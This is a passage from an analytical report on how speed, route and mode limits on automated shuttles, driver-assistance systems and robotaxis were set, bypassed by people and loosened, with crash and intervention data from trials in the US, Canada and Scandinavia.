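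With practice, the operators learned where the shuttle tended to fail and took control before it could. This made the service safer, but anyone who counts only incidents will miss some of the shuttle's weaknesses. Intervention logs need to include these early takeovers and the reason for each.

### The two errors of a boundary check

A limit that depends on conditions requires a check on whether those conditions hold, and the check can be wrong in two ways. In a missed exit, the check fails to detect that the vehicle is outside its permitted conditions, so the vehicle keeps driving in conditions it isn't fit for. A false exit is a mistaken finding that the vehicle is outside them, which leads to a needless stop or a cancelled service.

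As an invented example, take a shuttle that may stray up to 1 metre to the right of its path. It measures its offset and stops if the result is above a threshold *T*. The measurement equals the true offset *x* plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The chance that the shuttle stops is then

$$P(\text{stop}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - x}{\sigma}\right)$$

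where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the shuttle is really inside the limit, this is the chance of a false exit. If it is really outside, the chance of a missed exit is one minus this figure.

The table compares a shuttle inside the limit, at 0.8 metres off its path, with one outside it, at 1.2 metres. In the table, good positioning has a typical error of 0.1 metres and poor positioning has a typical error of 1 metre.

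| Threshold *T* | False exits, good positioning | Missed exits, good positioning | False exits, poor positioning | Missed exits, poor positioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 16% | 0.1% | 46% | 38% |
| 1.0 m | 2.3% | 2.3% | 42% | 42% |
| 1.1 m | 0.1% | 16% | 38% | 46% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.9 metres nearly eliminates missed exits under good positioning, but makes false exits seven times as common. This happens because the shuttle can respond only to its measurement, and a reading of 0.95 metres could come from a shuttle that is still within the permitted conditions or from one that has left them. A rule that stops one at that reading also stops the other.

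With poor positioning, the check is hardly better than chance at any of these thresholds. Bringing missed exits back down to 0.1% would require a threshold so strict that the shuttle would stop 99.5% of the time when it was only 0.8 metres off its path, which would make it of little practical use.

False exits can also make up most of the alarms staff see, because a shuttle is nearly always inside its domain. If it is outside in one check out of 1,000 and both error rates are 2.3%, there will be about 23 false alarms for every exit the check catches. Staff will soon learn to expect a false alarm, and managers will want a looser threshold.

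Reducing both errors together requires better information, which a second positioning system can provide if its errors are independent of the first's. If each system has error rates of 2.3%, a shuttle that stops when either one reports an exit misses only 0.05% of exits, but false exits rise to 4.5%. Tightening the threshold on a single system until it also had 4.5% false exits would still leave about 1% of exits missed. Independence is hard to guarantee, however. On a narrow street, tall buildings could weaken the satellite signal at the same time as fresh roadworks invalidate the lidar map.

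Planners can also keep the vehicle away from the edge in normal service. In the same example, a shuttle that stays within half a metre of its path would almost never trigger the strict 0.9-metre threshold by mistake. Setting permission narrower than the operating domain therefore lets the check be strict without constant false alarms.

No sensor measures whether a street is too complex, so people have to judge that, and they can make the same two errors. Before issuing a permit, Transportstyrelsen inspects the vehicle as it drives the proposed route, but the inspection covers only the traffic present at the time. In Gothenburg, the agency allowed passengers aboard, then withdrew the permit less than six weeks after the first ones boarded. If the withdrawal was right, the original approval was a missed exit. But the withdrawal may have been a false exit, if gentler braking and better driver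 training would have made the route safe. The trial ended without showing which decision was wrong.

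## How do people get around the limits?

People sometimes depart from the permitted conditions on purpose. For example, an attendant takes the controls to get past a parked van, a driver stuck behind a shuttle overtakes it, or a car owner uses driver assistance on a road the manual excludes. They usually do this because a limit is delaying them, and few intend to defeat a safety measure.

### Attendants who brake first

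The most detailed evidence about attendants comes from Fairfax County, Virginia, where an EasyMile shuttle ran between a Metrorail station and the Mosaic District. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute put five cameras aboard and analysed seven months of service beginning in October 2020.

The planners stretched the shuttle's limits before any attendant did. EasyMile advertised the vehicle as capable of Level 4 driving within certain operating domains. The planners chose a route that met a real transit need but had more traffic and more complicated streets than an EasyMile shuttle usually faced. They expected the shuttle to work there at Level 3, where a person has to take over when the automation can't handle a situation, so they relied on the attendant from the start.

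The researchers studied three kinds of event:

| Event | Who started it | Typical deceleration | Number in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Software | 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) | 148 |
| Soft stop | Attendant | 0.05 g (0.5 m/s²) | 449 |
| Manual manoeuvre round an obstacle | Attendant | – | 189 |

Forty-one events were judged safety-critical, meaning that someone's safety was at risk, for example in a near-crash. The shuttle had no crashes.

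An emergency stop was hard enough to slide an unbelted passenger off a seat, so attendants learned which situations were likely to cause one and braked gently before the software could brake hard. They had to act early because, at 7 mph, a soft stop takes 10 metres and more than six seconds, while an emergency stop takes about 1.7 metres and one second.

Over the seven months, soft stops and manual manoeuvres became more frequent per mile, and emergency stops became rarer. Attendants in Ann Arbor, Michigan, also intervened more as their trial went on, often for the passengers' comfort.

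A soft stop avoids the software's response without increasing the shuttle's speed or freedom of movement. Driving around an obstacle is riskier because the attendant takes the shuttle off its fixed path, perhaps into the oncoming lane.

### What early braking does to the safety figures

Anyone who looked only at emergency stops in Fairfax would think the software was improving. Suppose the software would brake hard *h* times per 1,000 miles if nobody intervened, and the attendant forestalls a share *r* of those stops. Then

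$$\text{recorded emergency stops per 1,000 miles} = h\,(1-r)$$

If *r* rises from 20% to 60% as the attendant gets to know the route, the recorded number halves with no change to the software.

The Fairfax totals give rough bounds on how often the software would have braked hard on its own. It would have done so 148 times if none of the attendants' soft stops prevented an emergency stop, and 597 times if all of them did. The true number is probably in between, because attendants also made soft stops for obstacles such as double-parked vehicles, where the shuttle might have slowed down gently by itself. The count excludes manual manoeuvres because most of them followed a stop.

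Early braking also distorts the evidence about where a shuttle has trouble. Stretches without clear lane markings had more soft stops and manual manoeuvres, while those with clear markings had more valid emergency stops (Hong and Klauer's term for stops with a real obstacle or threat). It is more likely that attendants distrusted the shuttle on unmarked roads and stepped in early, but let it drive where the markings were good, than that clear markings make a street more dangerous.

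Turning lanes showed a similar pattern. Attendants intervened more on stretches with left-turn lanes, while emergency stops and safety-critical events were most frequent on stretches with right-turn lanes. The researchers suspect that attendants paid less attention during right turns because right turns are easier. If so, the attendant's inattention offsets some of the advantage of a loop of right turns like the one in Las Vegas. This suspicion is based on one shuttle and a few stretches of road.

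The hard-braking counts from the SHOW project have the same weakness, because a stop at 0.5 m/s² is far below the 3 m/s² threshold and would not be counted. A site with skilled attendants could have a low count even if its software was poor, so some of the large differences between SHOW sites may be due to the attendants' skill.

In Fairfax, attendants started 638 of the 786 stops and manoeuvres, or 81%. Seven months without a crash is good evidence that the shuttle is safe with an experienced person aboard, but very weak evidence that the software is safe on its own. Traffic was also lighter than usual because of the pandemic, and the shuttle ran for only four hours a day, four days a week.

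Stepping in early is still better than leaving the software in charge, as the safety driver did in Gothenburg. But it can hide faults from the people who could fix them. According to the researchers, neither the manufacturer nor the company running the service had a way to use the reasons for these interventions to improve the software.

### The Whitby crash

The worst injury in these trials happened in manual mode. On 16 December 2021, an Olli shuttle in Whitby, Ontario, veered across the opposite lane, left the road and hit a tree, according to a police statement in *Durham Police* (Today's Northumberland, 2022). The attendant, who was alone aboard, went to a trauma centre with life-threatening injuries. *Whitby autonomous bus was in manual mode at the time of crash* (INdurham, 2022) reported that police later expected him to recover fully.

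In service, the shuttle's speed was capped at 20 km/h, its maximum in automated mode according to Daily Hive's *Self-driving bus crashes into GTA tree, critically injuring onboard attendant* (2021). Police found that the attendant had been driving manually before and during the crash. Durham Region Transit (2022) added that the shuttle was out of service at the time and the hazard systems it used in automated mode were not engaged. Those systems often stopped the shuttle abruptly when its radar or lidar detected an obstruction.

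The attendant may not have been trying to evade a limit. Shuttles need manual driving for routine jobs such as reaching a depot, and Durham Region Transit did not say why this one was being driven manually. Tenille Houston, chief executive of AutoGuardian, which trained the attendants, blamed "operator error" and said the attendant had not followed his training precisely. Yakub (2022), in *What autonomous shuttle setbacks in Whitby and Toronto tell us about safety*, reports her account and the company's entry requirements of five years' driving experience and three years without a moving violation. The company had an interest in blaming the attendant, but even if it was right, careful selection and training had not made manual mode safe.

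The speed cap may not have applied in manual mode either. In nearby Toronto, an Olli 2.0 could travel at 20 km/h in automated mode and 40 km/h in manual mode, according to the City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Trial Case Study*. The manual limit in Whitby may have been different, so Toronto's figure doesn't establish how fast the shuttle was going when it hit the tree. It does show that a change of mode can reduce protection by doubling the speed allowed. The EU's limit of 6 km/h for maintenance and recovery driving is much stricter.

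Toronto's project team concluded that deliberately mixing manual and automated driving may be appropriate when a vehicle can't handle every part of a route. This is a reasonable way to run a bus service, but it makes manual driving routine, so planners would need to decide how fast the shuttle may go in manual mode and which hazard systems stay on.

It is debatable whether the Whitby crash should count against automated shuttles. Dan Finley, an executive at Pacific Western Transportation, told Yakub that many incidents with autonomous vehicles were the fault of drivers or attendants, not the automation. His company had run ten shuttle pilots in western Canada without an incident. He was right that the Whitby shuttle was in manual mode, but attendants often take over because the automation can't do the job. Excluding manual crashes would therefore credit the software for the easy driving while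 blaming attendants for driving it couldn't handle.

The crash should count in a test of context caps because the capped service depended on a mode with fewer limits. However, drivers of ordinary buses also hit trees, and this was a single event in a project that covered only 2,390 km in both modes, too little to give a reliable injury rate.

### Drivers who won't wait behind a shuttle

The Fairfax shuttle averaged 6 to 8 mph on roads with a 25 mph limit. Excluding stops and manual manoeuvres did not significantly change this average, so the shuttle must have been slow between them too. A driver stuck behind it at 7 mph takes 8.6 minutes to travel a mile, compared with 2.4 minutes at 25 mph.

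A slow shuttle is also quick to overtake. If the overtaking car has to gain *L* metres on the vehicle ahead, the time it needs is

$$t = \frac{L}{v-u}$$

where *v* is the car's speed and *u* is the speed of the vehicle it passes. Suppose *L* is 25 metres and the car stays at 25 mph. Passing a vehicle that is doing 20 mph takes 11 seconds and 125 metres of road. Passing a shuttle at 7 mph takes about 3 seconds and 35 metres. The low speed makes overtaking more rewarding and also makes it look easier, even on a street where the driver can't see far enough ahead.

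Drivers in Fairfax took risks to overtake the shuttle illegally. Three-lane roads with a shared turning lane in the middle had the highest rate of safety-critical events of any lane layout. Drivers there passed the shuttle, potentially into oncoming traffic, and then cut in front of it.

Drivers can cut in front of the shuttle because it gives way. When a car pulls in too close, the software treats it as an obstacle and brakes hard. The overtaking driver saves a few minutes, but the shuttle's passengers may slide off their seats and the driver behind has to react to a sudden stop. Some drivers may also turn across the shuttle's path because they expect it to stop. The truck driver in Las Vegas had relied on similar caution when he backed towards the shuttle.

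The speed cap doesn't apply to other drivers, so overtaking the shuttle breaks no rule of the trial. Planners choose a low speed so that any collision will be mild, but a car overtaking in the wrong lane at 25 mph or more undoes part of that benefit by bringing back the risk of a severe one. If that car hits an oncoming vehicle, the shuttle may not appear in the crash statistics. The Virginia researchers allowed for this by also recording conflicts between other road users.

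A faster shuttle would give drivers less reason to overtake, which fits the Madrid simulation, where conflicts fell as the shuttle's speed rose. But a faster shuttle would be more dangerous to any pedestrian it hit. The Fairfax researchers instead recommended limiting the use of such shuttles in normal traffic and choosing roads with low speed limits, where other drivers have less to gain by passing.

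### Owners who use driver assistance in the wrong place

Car owners have no attendant or transit agency watching them. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot struck a truck's trailer that was turning across its path near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over.

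The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) separates "hard" constraints, which the car enforces, from "soft" ones, which are only instructions and warnings. For example, Autopilot would not start unless the driver wore a seat belt. When the car couldn't determine the speed limit, it capped its cruising speed at 45 mph unless the driver kept pressing the accelerator. But the limit on where drivers could use the steering feature was soft. It was an instruction in Tesla's manual to use the feature on highways and limited-access roads, which drivers enter and leave by ramps.

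That instruction mattered because Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, which is largely absent from roads that vehicles enter and leave by ramps. The crash happened on a highway with junctions where vehicles could turn across its lanes. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot on an undivided two-lane road, with the cruising speed set at 70 mph for almost 29 minutes.

Tesla could have enforced the limit. The car already used satellite positioning and commercial road data to identify the type of road it was on, which affected the maximum speed Autopilot allowed. That maximum was 5 mph over the posted speed limit on the two-lane road and 90 mph on the highway where the driver died.

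The check on the driver's attention was a hard constraint, but it was easy to satisfy. Autopilot measured whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. It ran for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. Each time, he touched the wheel before the second warning chime, and a touch averaging less than four seconds kept the system running for several more minutes.

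The driver may not have knowingly bypassed any limit. The NTSB couldn't establish whether he had ignored the manual's guidance or never known about it. It attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long. It asked manufacturers to build in safeguards that confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those safeguards.

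In September 2016, Tesla made Autopilot's attention check stricter by shortening the time before the first warning. A driver who triggered three alerts lost the steering feature for an hour or until they restarted the car. But Tesla still only loosely enforced limits on where Autopilot could be used. In 2017, a driver could still use it on any road with adequate lane markings.

A later federal investigation found the same weakness on a much larger scale. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could measure this. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for attention. NHTSA called the company an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver with permissive operation.

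Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023. Teslarati reported that the software update added checks when a driver used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers who were repeatedly inattentive. The update still let drivers use the feature off those highways. By January 2026, almost 99% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

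It is less clear that the update worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall and listed 20 crashes in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

In December 2025, the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a ruling that Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing was misleading. A month later, Tesla stopped including Autopilot on new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America. Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) attributes this to weak demand and profits. Buyers who want the car to steer itself now need a subscription to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which responds to traffic signals and is meant for a wider range of roads than Autopilot,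 but still needs an attentive driver.

Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government whether NHTSA had tested the cars' safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to interfere with the camera. The videos can't show how common this is, and some may be staged.

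### An enforced boundary with a weak attention check

Ford's BlueCruise enforces the kind of boundary the NTSB wanted, letting drivers take their hands off the wheel only on mapped, limited-access highways. Even so, two crashes in hands-free mode killed three people in early 2024. In both, a Ford travelling at more than 70 mph hit a stationary vehicle at night without braking.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows how much Ford permitted inside the boundary. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, although Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 mph, because of the risk of false alarms. Drivers could use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off. A feature that adjusted the cruising speed to the posted limit was optional,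 and drivers could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. In the Philadelphia crash, the car was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

The attention check was also easy to reset. A camera watched the driver's eyes, and the car gave a warning after five seconds of looking away. A glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds restarted the timer. A driver could in theory look away for

$$\frac{5}{5+0.2} \approx 96\%$$

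of the time and never get a warning.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for a total of one second, and otherwise looked at the car's central screen. He got two warnings in the last half-minute, so the check worked to some extent, but the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of those 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, expects a car to detect 10 seconds of looking away in any 30 and to restart its count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. The driver in San Antonio would have exceeded that threshold.

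The Philadelphia driver was impaired and probably using a phone, but seemed to be looking ahead. When investigators had a person in a similar car look at a phone on top of the steering wheel, the camera system classified the person as looking at the road.

In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds based on what a system can do. It also asked Ford to require automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise is in use and to reduce the speeding that BlueCruise allows. Regulators have been slow to act on similar requests. The NTSB had asked for better crash data from these systems in 2017, and NHTSA dropped a planned rule on the subject in 2025.

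### Why workarounds arise

People bypass a limit more when it interrupts legitimate work more often and when it costs them less to avoid. If a limit interrupts someone *n* times a day, then

$$\text{bypasses per day} = n \times P(t > k)$$

where *t* is what an interruption costs the person in time or annoyance, and *k* is what it costs to avoid it. *P*(*t* > *k*) is the share of interruptions for which avoiding the limit seems worthwhile. Some bypasses last for a whole trip, such as switching off emergency braking. The person then pays *k* once and escapes every interruption, so frequent interruptions make the bypass even more attractive.

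The drawbacks of a bypass, *k*, include effort, the chance of getting caught, and danger. But people can only weigh the danger they notice, and they may not care much about danger to others. An overtaking driver has more reason to think about a head-on crash than about a passenger sliding off a seat. Each bypass that ends without trouble probably makes the next one seem safer.

On this account, a stricter limit can provide less protection. In the earlier example of a shuttle that checks its distance from its path, tightening the threshold by 10 centimetres made false exits seven times as common. If the attendant responds to half of these exits by driving manually, the attendant will also drive manually about seven times as often. Software agents may create a similar problem when they ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

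The Fairfax trends fit this account but don't prove it. Traffic may have recovered from the pandemic during the seven months, which would have given attendants more reasons to intervene. But emergency stops should then have risen too, and they fell. EasyMile was planning an upgrade to reduce needless emergency stops, but it came too late for the researchers to use as a test. If attendants were braking early to avoid those stops, they should have braked less after the upgrade.

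This explanation fits the Ford drivers less well. Looking at a screen or a phone at 70 mph isn't legitimate work, and the attention warnings interrupted it for good reason. Ford needed to make the check harder to satisfy, for instance by requiring a longer look at the road, and issuing fewer warnings would not have helped.

Making a bypass harder has its own risks, because people sometimes need to overrule a machine quickly. A driver can override Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, which can help them get out of danger. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a driver who pressed it fully and crashed into a Texas home, killing a 76-year-old woman. Keolis faced the same trade-off after the Las Vegas collision, when it told attendants to keep the shuttle's controller out during every trip. This helps attendants move the shuttle away from a reversing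 truck, but it also makes it easier for them to switch to manual mode whenever the shuttle is slow.

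## What happened when the limits were loosened?

People work around limits because limits slow them down. A manufacturer can reduce that delay by building a vehicle that needs fewer limits, as the robotaxi companies have tried to do. Their record is a test of the main rival explanation for why the shuttles did little harm, which is that safety may come from driving well, and slow speeds on mapped loops only made up for software that drove badly.

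### The price of tight limits

Researchers who analysed more than 12 million position and motion records found that a shuttle averaged about half the speed of a bus on the same route. Because they shared a route, most of the gap probably comes from the shuttle's speed cap and its braking for anything nearby.

Halving the speed also raises the cost of a service. To keep a fixed interval between departures, an operator needs

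$$\text{vehicles} = \frac{L}{v\,h}$$

where *L* is the length of the round trip, *v* is the average speed including stops, and *h* is the interval. Take an invented 4 km round trip with a departure every 15 minutes. One bus averaging 16 km/h is enough. At 8 km/h, the operator needs two shuttles and two attendants, and each departure has room for about 15 people. Automation was supposed to save the driver's wages, but in this example it doubles the staff.

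Many passengers would also have been quicker on foot. A shuttle with an average wait of five minutes (Mcity's target) and a speed of 7 mph (typical of the Fairfax shuttle) is faster than walking at 5 km/h only on trips longer than about 750 metres. No two points on the Las Vegas loop were more than about 480 metres apart along the street. Some of its 32,827 riders may have been unable to walk that far, but most presumably rode out of curiosity, which isn't enough to sustain a permanent service.

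An agency that has tried such a shuttle has little reason to order more. Local Motors, which made the Olli shuttles used in Whitby and Toronto, closed in January 2022, and Navya sought reorganisation in 2023. Weak demand was probably only part of the reason, since both companies also had to pay to develop new technology. Their failures could also affect safety, because operators still running the vehicles may have nobody to repair them, as happened in Trelleborg. If a cap is so tight that nobody will pay for the service, the trial ends before it can produce the evidence needed to loosen the cap.

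### Removing the safety driver in Stavanger

Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed* describes how Stavanger, in south-west Norway, loosened its limits over nine years. The region began in 2017 with small shuttles in a business district. In June 2022, a Karsan e-ATAK, the model that later crashed in Gothenburg, started carrying passengers on relatively simple city streets. The route grew in 2023 to include junctions with traffic lights and a tunnel about 800 metres long. In 2026, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration approved operation without a safety driver on selected sections.

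Global Mass Transit's *NPRA approves driverless operation of Karsan e-ATAK autonomous bus in Stavanger, Norway* (2026) reported the approval on 15 April. Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver* relied on a press note from Applied Autonomy, which has an interest in the project because it supplies the remote supervision software. But the Norwegian engineering magazine Tu.no also reported the permit in July, with details that make it sound more limited. Someone stays aboard to help passengers and deal with unexpected problems, but not to drive. Staff at a control centre watch the bus through cameras, and it needs their permission to change lanes or overtake.

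The authorities therefore removed one limit and relied more on others. In Las Vegas, Navya had ruled out remote driving because of the network delay. Approving an overtake is much less sensitive to delay than steering, because a bus behind a parked van can wait a few seconds for an answer. But each approval needs the operator's attention, and Applied Autonomy wants one operator to oversee several buses at once. Hurried approvals become more likely as each operator covers more buses.

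Driverless running had not yet begun in July, so the permit was not evidence that running without a driver was safe. Tu.no expected it to start later that month, on a route much longer than the existing 2.6 km. Removing the driver and extending the route at about the same time would make it harder to tell which change had caused any new problem.

Staunstrup (2026), in *Norge blir först i Europa med förarlös buss*, reports four years of tests and calls Norway the first country in Europe with a driverless bus in regular service. That claim is doubtful, because Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) reported on 24 June that buses in Tampere, Finland, had started running without safety drivers that day.

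Four years of operation also provided limited evidence, because the project had only one bus. If the bus drove eight hours a day, 250 days a year, at an average of 15 km/h, it would have covered 120,000 km, or about 75,000 miles. Even with no injury crashes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 40 injury crashes per million miles, roughly ten times the human rate. The approval must therefore have depended mainly on how the bus handled particular situations and on the risk assessments for its route. Such evidence doesn't transfer easily to other streets, and a bus of the same model crashed in Gothenburg within an hour of its first passenger service.

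### What each step took in the Oslo region

Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, loosened a different limit, the fixed routes its earlier vehicles had kept to. In *Adapting Autonomous Vehicle Technology for Public Transport in Norway* (2025), Ruter describes five NIO cars with Mobileye driving software that could choose their own routes within a 20 km² area called Groruddalen. They drove in ordinary traffic at up to 60 km/h.

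Norwegian law requires operators to justify this kind of freedom in advance. *Veiledning til søker*, the guidance for applicants from the roads administration (Statens vegvesen), requires an application even for tests on closed or private land. A permit covers specific routes for a set period, and the vehicles' registration expires when the permit does. Ruter's application had 16 attachments on the technology and its risks. Officials asked follow-up questions and inspected every car.

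Mapping began in June 2023. The project obtained permission to drive with a safety operator on roads with limits of 60 km/h or less, and could carry passengers only after a further approval in September 2024. That approval set conditions for operator training, speed, reporting and data security. Ruter had hoped to show that the cars could drive at up to 90 km/h, and then to expand to 15 vehicles. Its final report describes the technology as capable of driving at 90 km/h without a safety driver, but the permit did not allow the cars to drive that fast or without a safety operator.

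The software still depended on the operators in winter. The cars drove themselves for a smaller share of the distance when the snow was deeper, though still more than 60%. The share fell sharply on days with heavy precipitation. Snow covered sensors and lane markings and narrowed the streets. In separate tests, Mobileye worked on telling snowbanks from parked vehicles and on occasional failures to locate the car.

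Ruter says the cars were the only public transport still running during the heaviest snowstorms. They could keep running because a person could take over, whereas several shuttle projects had to stop for the winter. The service therefore had a wider operating domain than its software, and running in a snowstorm does not show that the cars could have managed alone.

The operators often took control because they were uncertain, before the software had failed. Attendants in Fairfax did the same, but their reasons never reached anyone who could improve the software. Ruter's operators recorded what happened and reported it to the developer. The partners identified the main problems at a weekly meeting and took responsibility for fixing them, so early intervention gave engineers a chance to correct weaknesses in the software.

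Norway's Institute of Transport Economics observed the cars on video and found that they handled complex traffic notably better than the vehicles it had studied in the region from 2020 to 2022. They still had trouble when another road user's intentions were unclear. The institute warned against using its findings to predict how the cars would perform without an operator.

The pilot cost 69.5 million kroner, or about 7,700 for each of its 9,000 hours of driving. This was a research budget, so it is a poor guide to the price of a mature service, but it shows how expensive it is to gather evidence for a wider domain. Even at a constant 60 km/h, the cars would have covered only 336,000 miles, less than half the distance needed to show statistically that they injured people no more often than typical drivers.

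### Robotaxis at ordinary speeds

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for such a test. They operate within a mapped area without a human driver, but at the speed of ordinary traffic. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Over that distance, its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. They had about 180 such crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 typical drivers would have had. They had roughly 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where typical drivers would have had about 58. The figure of 3 is based on few crashes, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about 9, is 85% below the human figure.

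Waymo produced these figures itself, though its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and the underlying data are public. The company counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

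It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%, so the correction explains little of the advantage.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an outside check from IIHS, the insurance institute where Monfort and Mueller work. IIHS researchers reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the researchers had wrongly excluded as many crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate.

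Two earlier results are similar. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance claims analysis that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo.

| Who produced the figure | Driverless miles | What they counted | Difference from human drivers |
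|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo researchers | 7.1 million | Injury crashes | −80% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | −92% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Injury crashes | −81% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | −82% |

The later totals include many of the same miles as the earlier ones, so the four results are not independent. But the reduction in injury crashes stayed at about 80% while the distance grew 38-fold and the service spread to new cities.

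### Did easy streets produce the low rate?

Comparing a vehicle with human drivers on similar streets is a good way to measure its competence, but it does little to test a context cap. If Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same places, where they drive can't explain most of the difference.

Human drivers had more than three times as many injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (6.71) as in Phoenix (1.95). Waymo's rate was only slightly higher in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). If easy streets were the main reason for Waymo's low rate, the difference should have been much larger. By contrast, the shuttles' hard braking varied several hundredfold between sites. Police in the two cities may record injuries differently, which could exaggerate the contrast between human drivers and Waymo.

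The comparison with human driving is also imperfect. Waymo says its benchmark can't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars drive better than an attentive, sober person.

Rear-end collisions are the most common type of crash that remains, with 88 injury crashes. That is 48% below the benchmark, compared with a 96% reduction for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. According to Collision Repair Mag, the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, so most of the remaining rear-end crashes probably involve someone else hitting the Waymo. Good driving has reduced this danger less than others, and slow shuttles were also hit from behind.

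IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because its competitors don't publish their driverless mileage. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without their mileage it couldn't determine whether either fleet was safer than human drivers.

Higher speed without enough competence can be deadly. In March 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver aboard did not make up for the software's weaknesses. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the software's limitations, the supervision of the safety driver and the company's safety culture among the issues examined.

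### School buses, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's average injury rate is low, but its cars have repeatedly failed in a few specific situations. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that was signaling this way. Waymo said it had finished updating the software on 17 November, and it filed a recall in December.

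On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after that update, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus while students were boarding. The NTSB opened investigations into this incident and a collision on 23 January in Santa Monica, where a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing the street in a school zone. Both investigations were still open in April.

NHTSA then opened a new query to examine whether the fix had worked, which is not a finding that it failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

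Most of the known incidents came after the fix, but this is hard to interpret without mileage. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026 in the four areas where they had driven 170.7 million in all the years before. There could therefore be more incidents after the fix than before it even if the fix partly worked. But the Austin case shows that the fix was incomplete.

Freeways brought similar problems. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from state freeways (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The department said three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic.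 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488; another report puts it at 3,871. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

A stop arm, a row of cones and an officer's raised hand are all temporary boundaries that a person sets up inside the permitted area. A geofence can keep a car out of a neighbourhood permanently, but the car itself has to recognise a lane that closed an hour ago. The shuttles also had trouble when roadworks changed their streets, though they usually stopped. A more capable car is more likely to find a way through, which is dangerous when it should wait.

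Rare faults show up much sooner in a large fleet, but they also recur until the company finds a fix that works. Waymo's cars averaged at least 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so a fault that appears once per million miles would have shown up three or four times a week. The same fault would have appeared about once in 40 years on the Las Vegas loop.

### What remains of the limits

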